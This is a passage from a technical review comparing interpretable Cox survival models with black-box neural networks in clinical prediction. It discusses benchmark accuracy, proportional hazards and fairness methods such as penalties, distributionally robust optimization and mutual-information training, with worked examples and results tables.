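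For ranking, readers need the figures within each group and in each direction between groups, for both the original and revised models. If only the gaps were reported, the accelerated failure time model would look like the fairest stroke model. Four groups produce 16 figures per model, so researchers may have to choose the most important comparisons in advance or highlight the lowest value.

Every estimate also needs a confidence interval, along with the number of events and the share of censored patients in each group. To compare two models, researchers can resample the same patients many times and calculate the difference between the models each time. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals. Resampling does not account for the possibility that sicker patients left the study. Checking for that requires repeating the analysis under different assumptions about the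 patients who left, as Plečko did for readmission.

Before comparing the fairness of a Cox model and a neural network, researchers should recalibrate both in the same way on patients set aside for that purpose. Otherwise, one model may appear fairer only because its predictions lie closer to the average.

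## How accurate interpretable survival models are compared with black boxes

If a Cox model predicts as well as a neural network before anyone adds a fairness requirement, their fairness-accuracy frontiers start at the same accuracy. If the Cox model predicts worse, a developer could give up some of the network's accuracy for fairness and still have the more accurate model. Several large benchmarks have compared the two kinds of model without considering fairness.

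### Benchmarks on ordinary tables of data

Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, compared 19 existing methods on 34 datasets without introducing a new one. Every dataset had at least 100 events and more patients than predictors. They discussed the settings with the software's developers and gave each method 50 rounds of automatic tuning per adjustable setting. They ran the comparison twice, tuning once for C-index and once for integrated Brier score, and always scored the models on data held back from training.

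Cox regression came fifth for ranking and third for the Brier score, but no method significantly outperformed it on either measure. Some of the methods ahead of it are also interpretable, including an accelerated failure time model and CoxBoost, which builds a Cox model in small steps and produces an ordinary table of coefficients. The only black box ahead of Cox on the Brier score was the oblique random survival forest. Single decision trees did badly and were among the few methods that Cox clearly beat on ranking.

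These results do not prove that the methods are equally accurate. The significance tests compared average ranks, so they do not show how large the differences were, and machine learning did better on some individual datasets. Burk and colleagues also left out neural networks because they could not run them reliably. Their evidence on calibration is unclear because they list Cox among the poorly calibrated models on one test in the results section, but describe it as reasonably well calibrated on the same test in the discussion.

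In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods, including five neural networks, on 49 datasets with 26 to 100,000 records. For small and medium-sized datasets, they still recommend a Cox model with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. On large ones, XGBoost and two neural networks (DeepSurv and DeepHit) consistently did better than Cox. DeepHit, which predicts the chance of an event in each time interval, ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 records and at the top on larger ones.

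Many clinical studies have only a few hundred patients, so the result for small datasets applies to them. But the developers of QRISK3 had data on millions of patients, and a neural network might have beaten their Cox model. This is uncertain because some of the largest datasets in the benchmark come from business and finance.

Dening and colleagues also found that the choice of tuning metric can make black boxes look worse than they are. When they chose XGBoost's settings by integrated Brier score instead of C-index, the Brier score fell by 0.083 and the calibration error by about 92%, with no detectable loss in ranking. The penalised Cox model hardly changed. A study that tunes both models by C-index and then compares their calibration will therefore favour Cox.

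### Pretrained models

The newest competitors are pretrained models, which are large networks that developers train once on a wide variety of datasets, often artificial ones. A hospital gives the network its own patients' records along with a new patient's. The network then predicts the new patient's risk without further training, but it doesn't give the hospital a table of coefficients to read.

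Kim, Lai and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*, adapted general-purpose models for tabular data and tested them on 54 survival datasets with a median of 482 records. The best had an average C-index of 0.699, against 0.695 for Cox, and an integrated Brier score of 0.152, against 0.158. Neural networks trained from scratch did worse, with C-indices of 0.665 for DeepSurv and 0.622 for DeepHit.

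Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *SurvICL*, built a pretrained model for survival data and tested it on 63 datasets that they had not used during development. SurvICL had a better (lower) integrated Brier score than the rival method in 82.9% of its same-dataset comparisons, and Cox came second with 71.3%. These rates don't measure how large the differences were. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, SurvICL's lead over Cox was not statistically significant. On larger ones, SurvivalBoost, a set of boosted trees, did best.

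In *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (2026), an adapted pretrained model did clearly better than Cox on intensive-care records. Its C-index was 0.781, compared with 0.754 for Cox, in one American database, and 0.841, compared with 0.795, in another. A random survival forest did worse than Cox in the first database and only slightly better in the second.

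Agreement among the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data, because all four large ones draw on the same public collection, SurvSet. It supplied 43 of the 49 datasets used by Dening and colleagues, all 54 used by Kim and colleagues, and 39 of the 63 used by Alberge and colleagues.

Developers have also run many of the tests themselves. Alberge's team, for example, developed both SurvICL and SurvivalBoost. Developers know how to get the best from their own method and may give less attention to the Cox model they compare it with. This may help explain why *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (2025) found that machine learning predicted better in almost all cancer types, while the neutral benchmark found no significant gain. The review covered 196 studies, but only 39 reported results that could be compared, and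 their methods varied greatly.

### Newer readable models

Some developers have tried to make the Cox model more flexible while keeping it readable. *CoxKAN* (Knottenbelt, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the model's weighted sum with a small network. Each connection applies its own learned curve to its input, and each node adds up the results. After training, the software removes connections that have little effect and replaces the remaining curves with familiar functions, such as squares and exponentials, to produce a formula for the log hazard.

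The published version of *CoxKAN* reports C-indices up to 4% higher than the Cox model's across nine medical datasets. The preprint gives these C-indices for the five that contain clinical data:

| Dataset | Cox | DeepSurv | CoxKAN formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT (seriously ill hospital patients) | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.624 |
| GBSG (breast cancer) | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.683 |
| METABRIC (breast cancer, with four genes) | 0.632 | 0.643 | 0.650 |
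| FLCHAIN (deaths and an antibody blood test) | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| NWTCO (kidney cancer in children) | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.722 |

The smaller gains are less certain than they appear. The METABRIC test set had only 381 patients, so its C-index should be uncertain by about 0.03 to 0.04 in either direction, but the reported 95% interval runs only from 0.644 to 0.651. Knottenbelt and colleagues also took three of the DeepSurv results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the model. Dening and colleagues found in an independent benchmark that CoxKAN was competitive with other neural networks, especially for ranking. However, CoxKAN's Brier score got worse as the number of predictors grew, and it often failed to finish within the time limit when predictors outnumbered patients.

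The GBSG formula shows how a reader can find the reason for a prediction. It has a separate term for each predictor, and the term for the number of cancerous lymph nodes is

−1.2 exp(−0.02(nodes + 0.4)²).

Going from no cancerous nodes to ten raises this term by 1.06, which multiplies the hazard by 2.9. Going from ten to twenty multiplies it by only 1.15. The ordinary Cox model adds 0.06 to the log hazard for every node, so every ten additional nodes multiply the hazard by 1.8. A doctor can calculate every term this way and see which ones account for most of a patient's risk.

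This formula and those for METABRIC and FLCHAIN are additive models because each adds up one curve per predictor. CoxKAN's gains over Cox on the two breast cancer datasets therefore came from replacing straight lines with curves, which simpler additive methods can also do.

The SUPPORT formula is harder to read because the effect of age depends on whether the patient has cancer. Knottenbelt and colleagues could show this interaction in a plot, but an accurate formula for it needed a sine inside a hyperbolic tangent inside another sine. They say it is debatable whether such a formula makes the model easier to interpret.

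They checked the pattern by splitting the patients into four groups and fitting a Cox model for age in each:

| Patients | Change in hazard per ten years of age |
|---|---|
| No cancer | +22% |
| Cancer that has spread | +8% |
| Cancer that has not spread, aged 60 or under | −4% |
| Cancer that has not spread, aged over 60 | +3% |

This check works like a small survival tree with a Cox model in each leaf. To explain a prediction, a reader follows the patient's answers down the tree and reads the hazard ratios in the leaf. Such a model can show strong interactions clearly, but each Cox model is fitted to only part of the data. In the colorectal cancer study described earlier, fitting a separate Cox model to each racial and ethnic group lowered the AUROC in every group.

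The oblique random survival forest in the neutral benchmark uses Cox regression at each branch to find a weighted sum of predictors, then splits the patients by that sum (Jaeger, Welden and colleagues, 2022, *Accelerated and Interpretable Oblique Random Survival Forests*). A reader could follow one such tree, but the forest averages 500 of them. To measure a predictor's importance, Jaeger and colleagues reverse the sign of its weights throughout the forest and see how much accuracy falls. This shows how much the forest relies on the predictor overall, but does not explain one patient's risk.

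Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024), in *CoxSE*, take another approach and let the coefficients vary from patient to patient:

log hazard ratio = b₁(x)x₁ + b₂(x)x₂ + … + bₚ(x)xₚ.

A neural network produces the coefficients from the patient's record. The reader multiplies each coefficient by the patient's value for that predictor, and the largest products explain the prediction. The explanation is exact for that patient, but the coefficients may be quite different for someone else, and the reader cannot see why the network produced them. A second version, CoxSENAM, uses ideas from neural additive models so that developers can control how stable and consistent the explanations are.

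*Can Interpretability and Accuracy Coexist in Cancer Survival Analysis?* (Borole, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConSurv, a concept bottleneck model for breast cancer. The model first converts its inputs into scores for concepts that people recognise, then predicts risk from those scores. If one of the concepts were how fast the tumour's cells divide, a doctor could see that a high score had raised the patient's risk, but not how the network got that score from thousands of gene measurements. Borole and colleagues say ConSurv matches the best existing models, but they tested it themselves and on only one disease.

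### Where black boxes do better

Neural networks have the clearest advantage over Cox models on images, because they can learn from details that nobody thought to measure. A Cox model needs a list of measurements, and no single pixel in a scan has a stable meaning that a coefficient could describe, so someone has to measure features such as tumour size first. Long hospital records raise a similar problem, because a developer has to summarise thousands of readings before a Cox model can use them.

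Black boxes can also find interactions that nobody thought to include. In one of Knottenbelt and colleagues' simulations, risk depended on the distance between pairs of predictors. The Cox model's C-index was 0.511, barely better than chance, while the true formula scored 0.725. CoxKAN scored 0.723, so an interpretable model can sometimes find such interactions too.

Genomic data suit neural networks less well than people often assume. These datasets may contain thousands of genes but only a few hundred patients, so a network can easily learn patterns that are due to chance. Dening and colleagues found that the Brier scores of several neural networks got worse as the number of predictors grew. Penalised Cox models, random survival forests and boosted trees remained reliable when predictors outnumbered patients. A Cox model without a penalty often cannot be fitted to such data.

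### When hazards are not proportional

The Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that hazard ratios stay constant over time. If this assumption is wrong for a small group, the model can be badly calibrated for that group even when it is well calibrated for most patients.

Suppose everyone in group A has a hazard of 0.04 per year for ten years. In group B, the hazard is 0.12 per year for the first two years and 0.02 after that, as might happen if its members have more advanced disease at surgery. A Cox model uses group membership as its only predictor, and no one is lost to follow-up. If group B is very small, the baseline hazard comes almost entirely from group A. The model gives group B a hazard ratio of about 1.09, which makes the expected number of events in group B match the observed number over the ten years.

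| Risk within | Group A, real | Group A, predicted | Group B, real | Group B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 years | 18.1% | 18.1% | 25.9% | 19.5% |
| 10 years | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% | 35.2% |

The model's predicted risk for group B is nearly correct at ten years but much too low in the early years. If doctors gave extra care to patients with a predicted two-year risk of at least 10%, nobody in group B would receive it. A researcher who checked calibration only at ten years would not notice the early error.

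The result also depends on how long group B stays under observation. If everyone in group B left the study after two years, the model would estimate a hazard ratio of 3 and predict a ten-year risk of 70%, more than twice the real risk. Recalibrating the original model by multiplying group B's hazard by a constant would not solve the problem, because a constant large enough to correct the two-year risk would also raise the ten-year risk to 70%.

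Black boxes can have this weakness too. DeepSurv assumes proportional hazards, and *SurvKAN* (2026), which presents a fully parametric alternative, points out that CoxKAN does as well. DeepHit and random survival forests do not make this assumption, so with enough patients they could learn that group B's risk comes early.

A developer can also correct the Cox model without making it hard to read. A stratified Cox model gives each group its own baseline hazard but keeps one table of hazard ratios for the other predictors. In the example, it would predict group B's risk correctly at every time. But estimating each group's baseline hazard requires enough events, and a group of 100 patients like those in group B would have only about 21 in the first two years.

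### What average accuracy hides

The benchmarks report accuracy for whole datasets, so a model can score well and still predict poorly for a small group, because errors in that group barely affect the overall score. Many benchmark datasets are also too small to check such a group separately. For example, a group with 10 of a dataset's 100 events has too few for a useful estimate of either ranking or calibration.

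Censoring can also make errors harder to detect. Dening and colleagues applied D-calibration, a common calibration test, to the penalised Cox model. The test rejected the model in 24.6% of cases where at most 40% of records were censored, but never where at least 80% were. They attribute this to the test becoming less able to detect errors as censoring increases. Within one hospital, a model could therefore pass the test in a group whose members often leave the study and fail it in a group with complete follow-up, even if its predictions were equally poor in both.

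Models with almost the same overall accuracy, such as the random forest and LightGBM in the stroke study described earlier, can differ greatly in how fair they are to different groups. A Cox model that matches a neural network's C-index may likewise be much fairer or much less fair than the network.

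## Experiments with fair Cox models and their neural counterparts

In October 2019, Maryland's health department began using a predictive model to rank people on the waiting list for its Medicaid care programmes by how soon they are likely to enter a nursing home. Such programmes provide care at home to keep elderly and disabled people out of nursing homes, and they traditionally admit whoever has waited longest. Keya and colleagues developed the first fair Cox models with this waiting list in mind, and describe them in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*.

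### Adding fairness penalties to a Cox model

They kept the form of the Cox model and changed only how they fitted its coefficients. Training minimises

−log(partial likelihood) + λR,

where the partial likelihood is the product of fractions that ordinary Cox regression maximises, and R is one of the three fairness measures described earlier: individual, group or intersectional (for groups defined by several attributes at once). The group penalty, for example, is the largest difference between a group's average relative hazard, exp(b·x), and the average for everyone. Whichever penalty the developer chooses, the result is still a table of hazard ratios.

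Waiting-list records are not public, so Keya and colleagues used two other datasets. The FLC data, described earlier, cover 7,874 older residents of a Minnesota county, 27.5% of whom died during follow-up. The COMPAS data cover 10,314 offenders, 26.8% of whom reoffended. For each penalty, they chose the λ that gave the fairest model on validation data without lowering the C-index by more than 5%. The last column shows the largest difference between a group's average relative hazard and the overall average, with groups defined by age in FLC and by race in COMPAS.

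| Data | Penalty | C-index | Brier score | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC | None | 0.803 | 0.224 | 3.00 |
| FLC | Individual | 0.790 | 0.191 | 0.15 |
| FLC | Group | 0.777 | 0.195 | 0.29 |
| FLC | Intersectional | 0.789 | 0.198 | 0.40 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.665 | 0.188 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | Individual | 0.634 | 0.182 | 0.20 |
| COMPAS | Group | 0.658 | 0.181 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS | Intersectional | 0.645 | 0.179 | 0.04 |

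Every penalty made the models fairer by this measure but lowered the C-index by 0.007 to 0.031. The individual penalty, which does not use age groups, reduced the difference between age groups in FLC by 95%, more than the group penalty did. It probably did so by shrinking all the coefficients, which, as explained earlier, lowers the fairness score without changing who comes first on a waiting list.

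The Brier scores also improved, which is surprising for a method that gives up accuracy. Keya and colleagues suggest that the penalties reduce overfitting. On the FLC data, the ordinary model had a much better Brier score in training (0.130) than in testing (0.224), and the penalties narrowed this gap. But a Cox model with six predictors and about 5,000 training patients is unlikely to overfit much, and its C-index was slightly higher on the test data than on the training data. The gap more likely comes from how the test probabilities were calculated, in which case we can learn little about fairness from the improvement.

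### Protecting groups that nobody has listed

A group penalty protects only the groups that a developer lists. Hu and Chen avoid the list by using distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which researchers had tested on hospital records with little success. In their version, the developer chooses only a minimum subgroup size, α, and training aims for a low average loss in every subgroup that makes up at least that share of patients, whatever its members have in common.

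Nobody can check every possible subgroup, so the method minimises an upper limit on the loss of the worst one. If Lᵢ is patient i's loss, training searches for the model parameters and the number η that minimise

C × √(average of max(0, Lᵢ − η)²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1).

Patients whose loss is below η do not count, and the others count in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. Suppose eight patients have a loss of 0.2 and two have a loss of 1.0. With α = 1, all ten count equally, as in ordinary training. With α = 0.5, the best η is about 0.13, and each high-loss patient counts 13 times as much as each of the others. With α = 0.2, only the two high-loss patients count. The computer finds η, adjusts the model, recalculates every loss and repeats.

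A patient can have a high loss because something unlikely happened, not only because they belong to a disadvantaged group. In a Cox model, the loss for a patient who dies is the logarithm of the ratio of the total relative hazard of everyone still at risk to the patient's own. If 1,000 people are at risk with an average relative hazard of 1, the death of an average patient has a loss of ln 1,000 = 6.9, while the death of someone with a relative hazard of 0.1 has a loss of 9.2. Training that concentrates on such deaths will tend to shrink the predictions again, raising the lowest and lowering the highest.

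### How the Cox loss links patients together

The theory behind DRO assumes that each patient's loss depends only on that patient. The Cox loss breaks this assumption because its denominator is a sum over everyone still at risk. Adding one patient to the dataset changes the loss of every patient who died while the new patient was under observation. Hu and Chen tried three ways of dealing with this.

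The simplest approach is to ignore the problem and apply DRO to the ordinary Cox losses. Hu and Chen call this a heuristic because no theory explains why it should work.

Sample splitting divides the training patients into two halves. Each patient in one half is compared only with patients in the other half, whose records are treated as fixed, so the losses within a half no longer depend on each other. The halves then swap roles, and training uses the average of the two results. Hu and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, the quantity being minimised approaches its value in the whole population as the dataset grows. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of patients.

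The exact method works only for Cox models. It estimates the baseline hazard together with the coefficients, not in a second step. If H₀(t) is the baseline hazard added up to time t, a patient's loss becomes

H₀(t) exp(b·x) − ln[h₀(t) exp(b·x)],

without the second term if the patient was censored. Other patients do not appear in the formula. For example, suppose a patient has a relative hazard of 2, the baseline hazard is 0.01 per year at year 4, and it adds up to 0.05 by then. If the patient leaves the study in year 4, the loss is 0.10. If the patient dies, it is 0.10 − ln 0.02 = 4.01. In ordinary training, the two ways of writing the loss lead to the same coefficients, but under DRO they can differ. A censored patient always has a loss of zero in the usual version, but can have a positive loss in the exact one.

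### Results for linear and neural Cox models

Hu and Chen used the FLC data, along with data on 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients from the SUPPORT study and 28,018 breast cancer patients from the SEER cancer registry. They fitted ordinary (linear) and neural Cox models with and without the fairness methods. The table shows the change from the plain model to the heuristic version of DRO. IBS is the integrated Brier score, and imparity is the difference in C-index between groups, in percentage points.

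| Data and groups | Cox model | C-index | IBS | Imparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, by age | Linear | 0.803 → 0.796 | 0.174 → 0.141 | 0.54 → 0.05 |
| FLC, by age | Neural | 0.807 → 0.807 | 0.177 → 0.160 | 0.29 → 0.07 |
| SUPPORT, by sex | Linear | 0.603 → 0.573 | 0.230 → 0.221 | 1.43 → 0.44 |
| SUPPORT, by sex | Neural | 0.611 → 0.583 | 0.242 → 0.224 | 1.62 → 1.26 |
| SEER, by race | Linear | 0.703 → 0.693 | 0.213 → 0.187 | 2.52 → 2.31 |
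| SEER, by race | Neural | 0.710 → 0.683 | 0.220 → 0.187 | 2.60 → 2.58 |

At first sight, the fair linear model compares well with the fair neural one. Its imparity fell by more in all three datasets and ended lower. In SEER, it also ranked patients better. In FLC and SUPPORT, the neural model's C-index was still about 0.01 higher.

However, most of these differences in imparity are too small to distinguish from chance. The FLC test set had about 1,575 people and 430 deaths, so even the overall C-index has a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. A fall in imparity from 0.54 to 0.05 points is well within that error. Hu and Chen repeated each experiment ten times with different training and validation patients but the same test patients. The reported spread, which was only 0.0002 for the plain linear model's C-index in FLC, therefore leaves out the main source of chance.

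The tuning rule also affects how much accuracy the fair models appear to lose. Like Keya and colleagues, Hu and Chen chose the settings with the lowest imparity on validation data, provided that the C-index fell by no more than 5%. In SUPPORT, the C-index of the fair models fell by 4.8% (linear) and 4.6% (neural) on the test data. These losses therefore reflect the limit set by the rule, and a stricter limit might have kept much of the gain in fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy. A 5% fall is also larger than it sounds, because a C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance. The linear model's fall from 0.603 to 0.573 removed more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

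The comparison between linear and neural models can reverse with a different fairness method. Hu and Chen also tried the individual penalty from Keya and colleagues on the SEER data. With this penalty, the neural model had a better C-index than the linear one (0.698 against 0.689) and a lower imparity (1.57 against 1.98 points), but a worse Brier score (0.213 against 0.184). Both models had lower imparity with the penalty than with the heuristic DRO, although Hu and Chen describe the heuristic DRO as consistently better than the penalties on this measure.

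### Why fairness seemed to improve the Brier score

In all six comparisons, the fair model had a better Brier score than the plain one. This is more likely because the plain models were badly calibrated to begin with than because fairness training improves calibration, which would be a strong argument for using it.

Some fair models scored exactly zero on the two fairness measures that account for censoring. Hu and Chen explain that this happens because the measures ignore differences between two patients' predictions of up to 0.01 times the distance between their records. A model can therefore score zero by giving everyone nearly the same prediction.

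In SEER, the fair linear Cox model scored zero on both measures and had an integrated Brier score of 0.187, against 0.213 for the plain Cox model, which made far more use of the patients' records. In FLC, a fair linear model that also scored zero had a Brier score of 0.133, against 0.174 for the plain model. By a rough calculation, if 30% of people die at an even pace over the follow-up, predicting the average risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.12. A plain model that predicts less accurately than this while ranking 80% of pairs correctly must put its predicted risks on the wrong scale. Recalibration would probably have improved its Brier score at least as much as the fairness training did, without worsening its ranking.

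The versions of DRO with better theoretical support sometimed had much worse Brier scores. The exact linear model scored 0.392 in FLC, more than twice the plain model's score. In SUPPORT, sample splitting gave 0.457 for the linear model and 0.639 for the neural one. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everybody at every time. These models still ranked patients only slightly worse than the heuristic version, if at all, so someone who looked only at the C-index would not have noticed the problem. The exact neural model did not have this problem in FLC or SEER, but its imparity was higher than the plain network's in FLC and hardly lower in SEER.

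The choice of fairness measure also mattered. When Hu and Chen tuned the neural model to make similar predictions for different age groups in FLC, the difference in predictions almost vanished, but the model's imparity rose to 2.43 points, about eight times that of the plain network.

### Networks without proportional hazards

Hu and Chen also made fair versions of two networks that do not assume proportional hazards, DeepHit and SODEN. SODEN uses a network to describe how the hazard changes over time. Its loss does not compare patients, so DRO can be applied to it directly.

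| Data and groups | Network | C-index | IBS | Imparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, by age | DeepHit | 0.794 → 0.796 | 0.156 → 0.197 | 1.20 → 1.04 |
| FLC, by age | SODEN | 0.779 → 0.786 | 0.148 → 0.143 | 1.18 → 1.04 |
| SUPPORT, by sex | DeepHit | 0.603 → 0.593 | 0.215 → 0.245 | 0.59 → 1.20 |
| SUPPORT, by sex | SODEN | 0.628 → 0.618 | 0.193 → 0.194 | 1.75 → 1.63 |
| SEER, by race | DeepHit | 0.716 → 0.711 | 0.172 → 0.279 | 3.28 → 3.01 |
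| SEER, by race | SODEN | 0.713 → 0.691 | 0.155 → 0.208 | 2.49 → 1.64 |

DRO did not work reliably here either. It doubled DeepHit's imparity between the sexes in SUPPORT and raised DeepHit's Brier score in all three datasets. The largest increase in Brier score was in SEER, where the C-index hardly changed.

Neither network was better than the linear Cox model on every dataset. In FLC, the fair Cox model matched or beat both fair networks on the C-index and had a much lower imparity. In SUPPORT, plain SODEN ranked patients considerably better than the fair Cox model, with a C-index of 0.628 against 0.573, but its imparity was 1.75 points against 0.44. In SEER, plain SODEN had a C-index 0.02 higher than the fair Cox model's and a better Brier score, and its imparity was only 0.18 points higher. A developer might reasonably choose SODEN without any fairness method for SEER, although recalibrating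 the Cox model may reduce the difference in Brier score.

Hu and Chen say that they did not set out to find which model is the most accurate or the fairest, but they plotted the trade-off for their fair neural models as α varied from 0.1 to 1, and fair DeepHit had the best trade-off. The plot omits the linear Cox model. It measures fairness by how similar the predictions are, so it does not reflect DeepHit's poor calibration. When they tuned DeepHit for similar predictions between racial groups in SEER, its Brier score rose to 0.412.

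DRO training does not use a list of sensitive attributes, but Hu and Chen chose α by checking fairness between known groups on validation data. They leave open how a developer could choose α without group information.

### Making predicted survival times independent of group

In *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, Do, Chang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier methods for comparing relative hazards and ignoring the baseline hazard, which also affects the predicted probabilities. Their method, FAST, applies demographic parity to the whole survival curve by penalising any statistical link between a patient's predicted survival time and a sensitive attribute.

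FAST measures the link with mutual information, which is how much you learn about one quantity from knowing another. It is zero only if the two are independent. In the earlier example of two equally large groups with risks of 10% and 20%, the mutual information between group and event is 0.010. The average loss increases by the same amount when a model predicts 15% for everyone.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for survival times, so Do and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network. At each training step, they draw a possible survival time for each patient from the model's predictions and pair it first with the patient's real group, then with the group of another patient chosen at random. The second network learns to tell the real pairs from the random ones. The better it does, the more information the predicted times contain about group membership, so they train the survival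 model to make the pairs harder to tell apart.

They tested FAST on three kinds of network, using FLC, SUPPORT and the Framingham heart study. They defined groups by sex in FLC and Framingham and by race in SUPPORT. They chose settings to reduce the difference in Brier score between groups without raising the overall Brier score by more than 5%. The table shows how three methods changed a neural Cox model's original results. The group gap is the largest difference in average predicted survival between groups.

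| Data | Method | Group gap | Brier score | Calibration error | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC | FAST | −71% | +1% | +29% | −0.4% |
| FLC | Group penalty | −51% | +14% | +148% | −2.9% |
| FLC | DRO | −51% | +14% | +150% | −2.9% |
| Framingham | FAST | −4% | 0% | −3% | −0.2% |
| Framingham | Group penalty | −25% | +37% | +13% | −9.1% |
| Framingham | DRO | −50% | +14% | +59% | −15.7% |
| SUPPORT | FAST | −23% | +1% | +1% | −0.3% |
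| SUPPORT | Group penalty | −29% | +39% | +22% | −7.4% |
| SUPPORT | DRO | −27% | +38% | +19% | −7.4% |

FAST lost very little accuracy, but it also achieved very little in Framingham. The older methods did much more harm, raising the Brier score in all three datasets, whereas heuristic DRO lowered it every time in Hu and Chen's experiments with neural Cox models. These results are compatible if shrinking the predictions helps a badly calibrated model and harms a well calibrated one. The plain neural Cox model of Do and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.088 in FLC, compared with 0.177 in Hu and Chen's study, though the two teams calculated the score differently.

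This comparison may have been unfair to the older methods. The group penalty and DRO work quite differently, yet they had almost identical effects in FLC and SUPPORT. The tuning rule should also have excluded settings that raised the Brier score by 14% to 39%, unless no setting met the limit or the test data differed greatly from the validation data. A shared feature of the software, such as how it estimated the baseline hazard, could explain both findings.

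With DNNSurv, another of the networks, FAST lowered the Brier score in FLC by 0.9% but more than doubled the calibration error, from 3.6 to 8.8 percentage points. In Framingham, FAST moved the neural Cox model's predictions towards the middle of the observed survival curves for men and women. The original network had overestimated women's risk, perhaps because it did not include sex as a predictor. Adding it would be a more direct way to get accurate risks for both groups, but demographic parity rules out predictions that reflect a real difference between them.

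The most useful result concerns unequal follow-up. Do and colleagues shortened men's follow-up in the training data in steps, from 15 years to 7 in FLC and from 35 to 15 in Framingham. In the ordinary networks, the difference in Brier score between men and women grew as men's follow-up shrank. FAST reduced this difference at every step while keeping the overall score within the 5% limit. The shorter follow-up affected calibration more than rankings, so comparing only C-indices could have missed much of the damage.

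None of these tests included a linear Cox model. FAST should work with one, because it can be added to any survival model with a suitable likelihood. Do and colleagues point out that this would require a neural network to estimate the mutual information. But that network is needed only during training, so the finished model would still be an ordinary table of hazard ratios. These experiments don't show whether the linear model would lose more accuracy than a neural Cox model.

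### Training across hospitals that cannot share records

Small groups are easier to protect with data from many hospitals, but privacy rules may prevent hospitals from pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own patients and shares only the model's parameters, which a central computer combines. The Cox loss is awkward here because it compares patients who may be at different hospitals. *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* gives this as a reason why earlier fairness methods do not suit federated training.

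Rahman and Purushotham (2025) avoid the comparisons in *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* by using pseudo values, as they did in their earlier models Fair DeepPseudo and Fair PseudoNAM. A pseudo value replaces a patient's unknown outcome with a number measuring how much the patient contributes to the Kaplan–Meier estimate. With n patients, it is n times the estimate for everyone, minus (n − 1) times the estimate without that patient.

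In the earlier example of censoring, 450 of the 1,000 patients in group B left after two and a half years without an event. The estimated five-year survival is 0.80 with all 1,000 patients and 0.79991 without one of those who left. That patient's pseudo value is therefore 1,000 × 0.80 − 999 × 0.79991 = 0.89, which is also the estimated chance that someone who is event-free at two and a half years will remain so until year five. A model can learn to predict this number as if it were an observed outcome.

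Each patient now has a separate loss, so DRO applies without sample splitting. *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* calls the resulting neural network PseudoDRO. When the central computer combines the hospitals' models, it also uses their C-indices, so that the final model performs more evenly across hospitals. Rahman and Purushotham report that the whole system, FairFSA, was fairer and more accurate than existing federated survival methods on data that differed between hospitals.

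That result favours their system over other federated ones, but it does not show that a network is fairer than a Cox model trained the same way. The difficulty with the Cox loss does not rule out Cox models either, because Hu and Chen's exact version also gives each patient a separate loss. Hospitals could in principle use it to train a readable Cox model together. They would have to agree on a shared baseline hazard, and the exact linear model's poor Brier scores suggest they would also have to recalibrate the result.

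### Mixing a forest with a very simple Cox model

Fairness methods can also be applied to a model that somebody else has already trained. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, combine a random survival forest with a Cox model that has only one predictor:

combined survival = w × forest's prediction + (1 − w) × Cox prediction.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and can be the same for everyone or depend on the patient's record. The method sets w to keep the combined predictions close to the forest's while reducing the difference in average survival between groups. A weighted average of two survival curves is always a valid survival curve, but adding a correction to the forest's predictions may not produce one.

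The Cox model improves fairness because it contains so little information. If it predicts nearly the same survival for everyone, mixing it into the forest pulls the predictions towards the average, so the method risks the same shrinkage as penalizing a Cox model.

Zhao and Ng tested it on 481 heart attack patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The forest used 1,000 trees, and the Cox model used only the length of the hospital stay. When they adjusted the Cox model and the weight together, accuracy stayed fairly stable. When they fixed the Cox model in advance and adjusted only the weight, the difference between men and women fell further, but so did accuracy. In a second dataset, on how long 1,129 employees stayed in their jobs, several versions reduced this difference with little loss of accuracy at some penalty strengths.

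The heart-attack test set had only about 96 patients and 50 deaths, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. Zhao and Ng did not compare the forest with a Cox model that used all nine predictors. Such a model might have been nearly as accurate as the forest, and doctors could have interpreted it. They cannot interpret the combined model in the same way, because most of its detail still comes from 1,000 trees.

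## Experiments with fair additive models and fairness-guided model choice

Rahman and Purushotham compared an interpretable survival model with a black box by training both on the same patients with the same fairness penalty. The interpretable model, Fair PseudoNAM, is an additive network with one set of curves per predictor, and the black box, Fair DeepPseudo, is an ordinary deep network.

### How the two networks learn

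Both networks learn from pseudo-values, the numbers described earlier that replace each patient's outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where half of those still event-free left at two and a half years, the pseudo-values for five-year survival are:

| Patient | Number of patients | Pseudo-value |
|---|---|---|
| Had the event in the first two and a half years | 100 | 0 |
| Left at two and a half years | 450 | 0.89 |
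| Had the event later | 50 | −0.89 |
| Event-free at five years | 400 | 1.11 |

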